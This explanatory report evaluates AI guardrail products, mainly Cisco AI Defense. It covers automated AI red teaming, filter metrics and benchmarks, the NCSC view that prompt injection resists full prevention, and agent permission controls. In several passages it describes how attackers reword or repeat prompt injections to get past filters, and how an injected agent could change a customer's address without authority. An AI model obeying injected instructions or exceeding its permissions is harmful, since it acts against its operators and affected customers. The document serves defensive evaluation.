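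On November 9, 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that it would expand AI Defense's red teaming by adding Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to the part that designs attacks for a particular application. Chang and Varakantam (2026) explain in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the user describes in plain language what to test for. The software then studies the target, tries attacks, and changes its approach based on the target's answers. Claude Mythos is meant to supply better ideas for attacks and write the messages that carry them out.

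Customers choose the target and the objective, and Cisco's software runs the test, but customers will not be able to use Claude Mythos directly. The software attacks only systems the customer has permission to test, and ties each test to a named person. Narcisi reported that the feature was "coming soon" for selected enterprises, with dates still subject to change.

The former Robust Intelligence team had already used one AI model to attack another. In December 2023, the company published a post titled "Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs in Under a Minute". The main change is that Cisco can now use a much stronger attacking model.

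Cisco's current marketing rarely uses the name "AI Firewall". Chang and Varakantam write of "runtime guardrails" and "adaptive guardrails", while Cisco's page about Robust Intelligence uses "AI Firewall" for something the startup pioneered. Cisco appears to have retired the term as a product name but still uses it to describe the startup's history.

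## How well did the protection work, and how could a buyer tell?

On its product page, Robust Intelligence claimed that the AI Firewall had "the broadest coverage and the greatest performance of any guardrail offering". It attributed this to automatic updates from red teaming and newly collected attacks. Such updates may improve a filter, but they don't show how good it is. The company gave no detection rate, false positive rate or comparison with a competitor. It also called the interface "blazing fast" without giving a time.

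There appears to be no published test of the AI Firewall, independent or otherwise, from the company's years as a startup. The available measurements date from 2026 and are of the firewall's successor, Cisco AI Defense.

### The figures that matter

A filter's detection rate, which researchers call recall, is the share of attacks it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. A buyer needs both figures, because a filter could catch every attack by blocking every message.

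The buyer also needs to know how common attacks are. In a hypothetical example, a bank's assistant receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts will stop 95 attacks and flag 999 harmless prompts. Both rates sound excellent, but the filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is only about 9% because harmless prompts outnumber attacks by almost a thousand to one.

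Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the time on the bank's prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports how filters did on datasets unlike those they were built for. A filter from the company Protect AI was right 97% of the time but caught only 55% of the attacks. Filters from LangKit and Microsoft's Azure caught 65% and 59%. A buyer should ask for results on attacks the filter has not seen, since a vendor can tune a product to do well on familiar ones.

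Delay matters too. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, recommend measuring, both in normal use and under attack, how much a filter adds to the 95th-percentile response time (the time within which 95% of requests finish). They work for NeuralTrust, which sells such products, but their advice is sensible because an average can hide a slow minority of requests.

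More thorough checking can be very slow. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested an LLM that reads security logs, first alone and then behind Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. Alone, the LLM caught 50 of 200 attacks. With the guardrails, the system caught 189 and wrongly blocked one harmless log, but the median delay rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14. An attack blocked at the first check took about half a second, but anything that passed had to wait for three model calls in a row, so harmless inputs waited longest.

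Faster filters may be less accurate. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compares several using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. An open-source filter called iad-v3 took 0.038 seconds on average, while OpenAI's GPT-4o took almost a second. On one dataset, iad-v3 scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.87, but on another their scores were nearly equal.

### Tests of Cisco AI Defense

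The main outside test comes from the AI services company ML6. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, June 2026) compared four products on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. The set included prompt injections, attempts to get around policies, and ambiguous or ordinary requests. ML6 ran each product at or near its default settings.

| Product | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
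|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 0.845 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 0.802 |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 0.700 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 0.453 |

Cisco had the best combined score. Google's product caught almost exactly the same share of attacks, so Cisco's lead over it came from raising fewer false alarms.

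This is decent evidence that AI Defense was competitive on this task, but the precision figure would not hold for a live chatbot. At the same rates, the bank in the example would stop 84 of its 100 daily attacks and flag about 8,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be a real attack. The number of false alarms might be lower in practice because ML6 deliberately included confusing prompts, such as ones containing the Dutch word "hoe", which means "how" but can set off a filter built for English.

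Sendín doesn't break the results down by type of attack or explain how ML6 decided which ambiguous prompts were harmful. His biography mentions industry collaborations with organizations including Cisco, which later called the benchmark independent. A buyer should know about the connection, though it doesn't mean the numbers are wrong. Cisco's product also processed the whole dataset fastest, in about 10 minutes, while AWS took about two hours. Those times depend partly on rate limits and are a poor guide to how long one customer would wait.

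Cisco followed with its own test in nine languages, using about 5,800 to 5,900 conversations in each. About 14% were attacks. F1 scores ranged from 0.796 in Arabic to 0.860 in Portuguese, and false positive rates from 2.3% to 5.8%. Cisco labeled the test data using its own definitions of each threat, so the scores partly measure how closely the filter's results match those definitions. Cisco also reported that 90% of requests finished within 40 milliseconds and 99% within 250, delays few users would notice.

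Cisco wrote that the false positive rate would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. But it defines that rate as the share of legitimate traffic that the filter wrongly flags, so the number of attacks doesn't affect it. The rate could fall if customers' harmless messages were easier to judge than those in the test, but the test already consisted mostly of general conversation. Rarer attacks would lower precision. At Cisco's rates, the invented bank would still get roughly 2,300 to 5,800 false alarms a day.

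Cisco also misread a competitor's result in the post. It blamed false alarms for one product's F1 score of 0.453, which is the AWS score in ML6's table. But AWS had the lowest false positive rate of the four products. It scored low because it missed two-thirds of the attacks, and even with no false alarms it would have scored only 0.49.

Buyers can learn more by testing a filter on their own traffic. The counts on the Datadog dashboard show how often the Firewall flagged something, but not whether it was right. Staff could read a sample of the flagged messages to estimate precision. Missed attacks are much harder to find. In the bank example, the 5 missed prompts are among 98,906 that passed, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The bank would do better to send its own attacks, including new ones, and count how many got through. Sendín advises testing in the languages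 customers speak and including angry customers and unclear requests.

### The OWASP coverage table

Robust Intelligence also made a claim about coverage, publishing a table that compared AI Validation and the Firewall with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a public list of common risks. Two of these risks concern what an LLM can do as well as what it can write. Excessive agency means giving an LLM more power to act than it needs or can safely use. Insecure plug-in design covers weaknesses in the tools an LLM can call.

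The company's pages contain two versions of the table, and both mark excessive agency and plug-in design "not applicable." Excessive agency has one mark in each version. The versions disagree about plug-in design, which has one mark in the first and two in the second. Two marks would mean that neither product covered it. Where a risk has only one mark, the text doesn't show which product the mark refers to.

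OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, a directory of security products, provides weak evidence that the marks belong in AI Validation's column, which would imply that the company thought the Firewall did address excessive agency. A Cisco entry listed under testing, probably AI Validation, names five risks but neither of these two. However, the entry also leaves out supply-chain risks, which Robust Intelligence said AI Validation covered.

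A text filter cannot by itself limit what an agent, an LLM application that takes actions, is permitted to do. Suppose the bank lets its assistant change customers' addresses. "Change the address to 12 Elm Street" is a polite, ordinary sentence. Whether the assistant should obey it depends on who is asking and whose account it is, and the system that holds the accounts has to enforce that. If the assistant can change anyone's address, one missed prompt injection could let an attacker do the same.

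Excessive agency has become a more prominent risk. It ranked eighth on the list the company used, and ReversingLabs reports that it rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 edition to third in 2026.

### Can a filter recognize every malicious instruction?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the main objection to relying on filters in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the data, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

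An LLM has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved document as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the model may still follow instructions in it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

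The warning about phrases applies most directly to signatures, but a classifier also has to estimate from the text whether someone means harm. Guardrails have also been vulnerable in practice. Robust Intelligence itself advertised that its researchers had found security flaws in NeMo Guardrails.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. But repeated attempts leave traces, and David C recommends logging enough to notice them early.

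Vendors reply that a filter is only one layer of protection. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose five layers. The first limits the number of requests, the second checks users' identities and permissions, and the third inspects the format of messages. Only the fourth tries to recognize a malicious prompt from its meaning, and the fifth looks for attacks that build up over a conversation. They argue that these layers would be unnecessary if every application were secure, but that developers often rush or lack the expertise.

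A separate filter also has practical advantages. Robust Intelligence advertised that its platform worked with "any model" and received regular updates based on new attacks. A bank using several LLMs could put the same filter in front of all of them, and the vendor could add a detection without waiting for each model's maker to retrain it. These are good reasons to have a filter, but they don't address David C's point about what happens when the filter misses something.

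Defenders can also point to OWASP's incident data. OWASP's 2026 top ten list gives 75% of the weight to a community vote and 25% to incident records, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the difference to years of defensive work. That could be right, but attackers may also have had easier methods, or victims may not have noticed or reported the attacks. The data also don't separate the effect of filters from that of other defenses.

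The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The NCSC accepts that some techniques make attacks harder, and NeuralTrust wants controls on tools as well as text. David C would put most of the effort into fixed limits on what the system can do. He endorses the rule that when an LLM reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading an email from a stranger should then have no more access to the bank's systems than the stranger has. He adds that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a business cannot accept the remaining risk.

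### From text to permissions

In February, Cisco (2026) announced guardrails that inspect an agent's interactions with its tools to detect tampered tools and prompts meant to trigger unauthorized actions. It also added a catalog of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. AI Defense could now work with NeMo Guardrails, whose weaknesses Robust Intelligence had previously publicized.

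By May, the Cisco data sheet for AI Defense listed controls that let customers allow or block an agent's tools, partly according to the risks that Cisco's scans find. These controls don't depend on recognizing malicious wording. If the bank blocks its assistant from using the address-change tool, a clever prompt won't unblock it. Cisco also promises in the data sheet to detect "intent hijacking" and deceptive behavior, but this still requires the software to interpret what an agent is doing.

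Other Cisco products handle more of the permissions. In March, Cisco (2026) announced that customers could register each agent in Duo, its identity service, under a named human owner. The agent would get narrow, temporary permissions, and all its tool traffic would pass through a gateway. Cisco presented these features as part of Duo and Secure Access, its network access service, so a customer that bought only AI Defense might not have them. Chuvakin (2026) writes in *Firewalling the AI Era* that ordinary network firewalls can also help by showing which systems an agent reaches and enforcing limits at the boundaries between them.

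Testing has also expanded. Chang and Varakantam write that organizations now have to consider how agents behave once connected to tools and sensitive resources. Customers can use Policy Studio, a part of AI Defense, to turn the weaknesses that red teaming finds into custom guardrails. Cisco says Policy Studio also evaluates each guardrail's accuracy over time. That could help a buyer, provided the buyer also checks the results against its own cases.

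Cisco's February and March announcements and its May data sheet give no detection or false positive rates for the new agent protections. ML6 measured how well AI Defense classified prompts, not whether it stopped an agent from misusing a tool. A buyer would have to test that separately by giving an agent a forbidden task and checking whether the action went through. The permissions need testing too, because a list that allows the bank's assistant to issue refunds doesn't by itself limit the amount or check that the money goes to the right customer.
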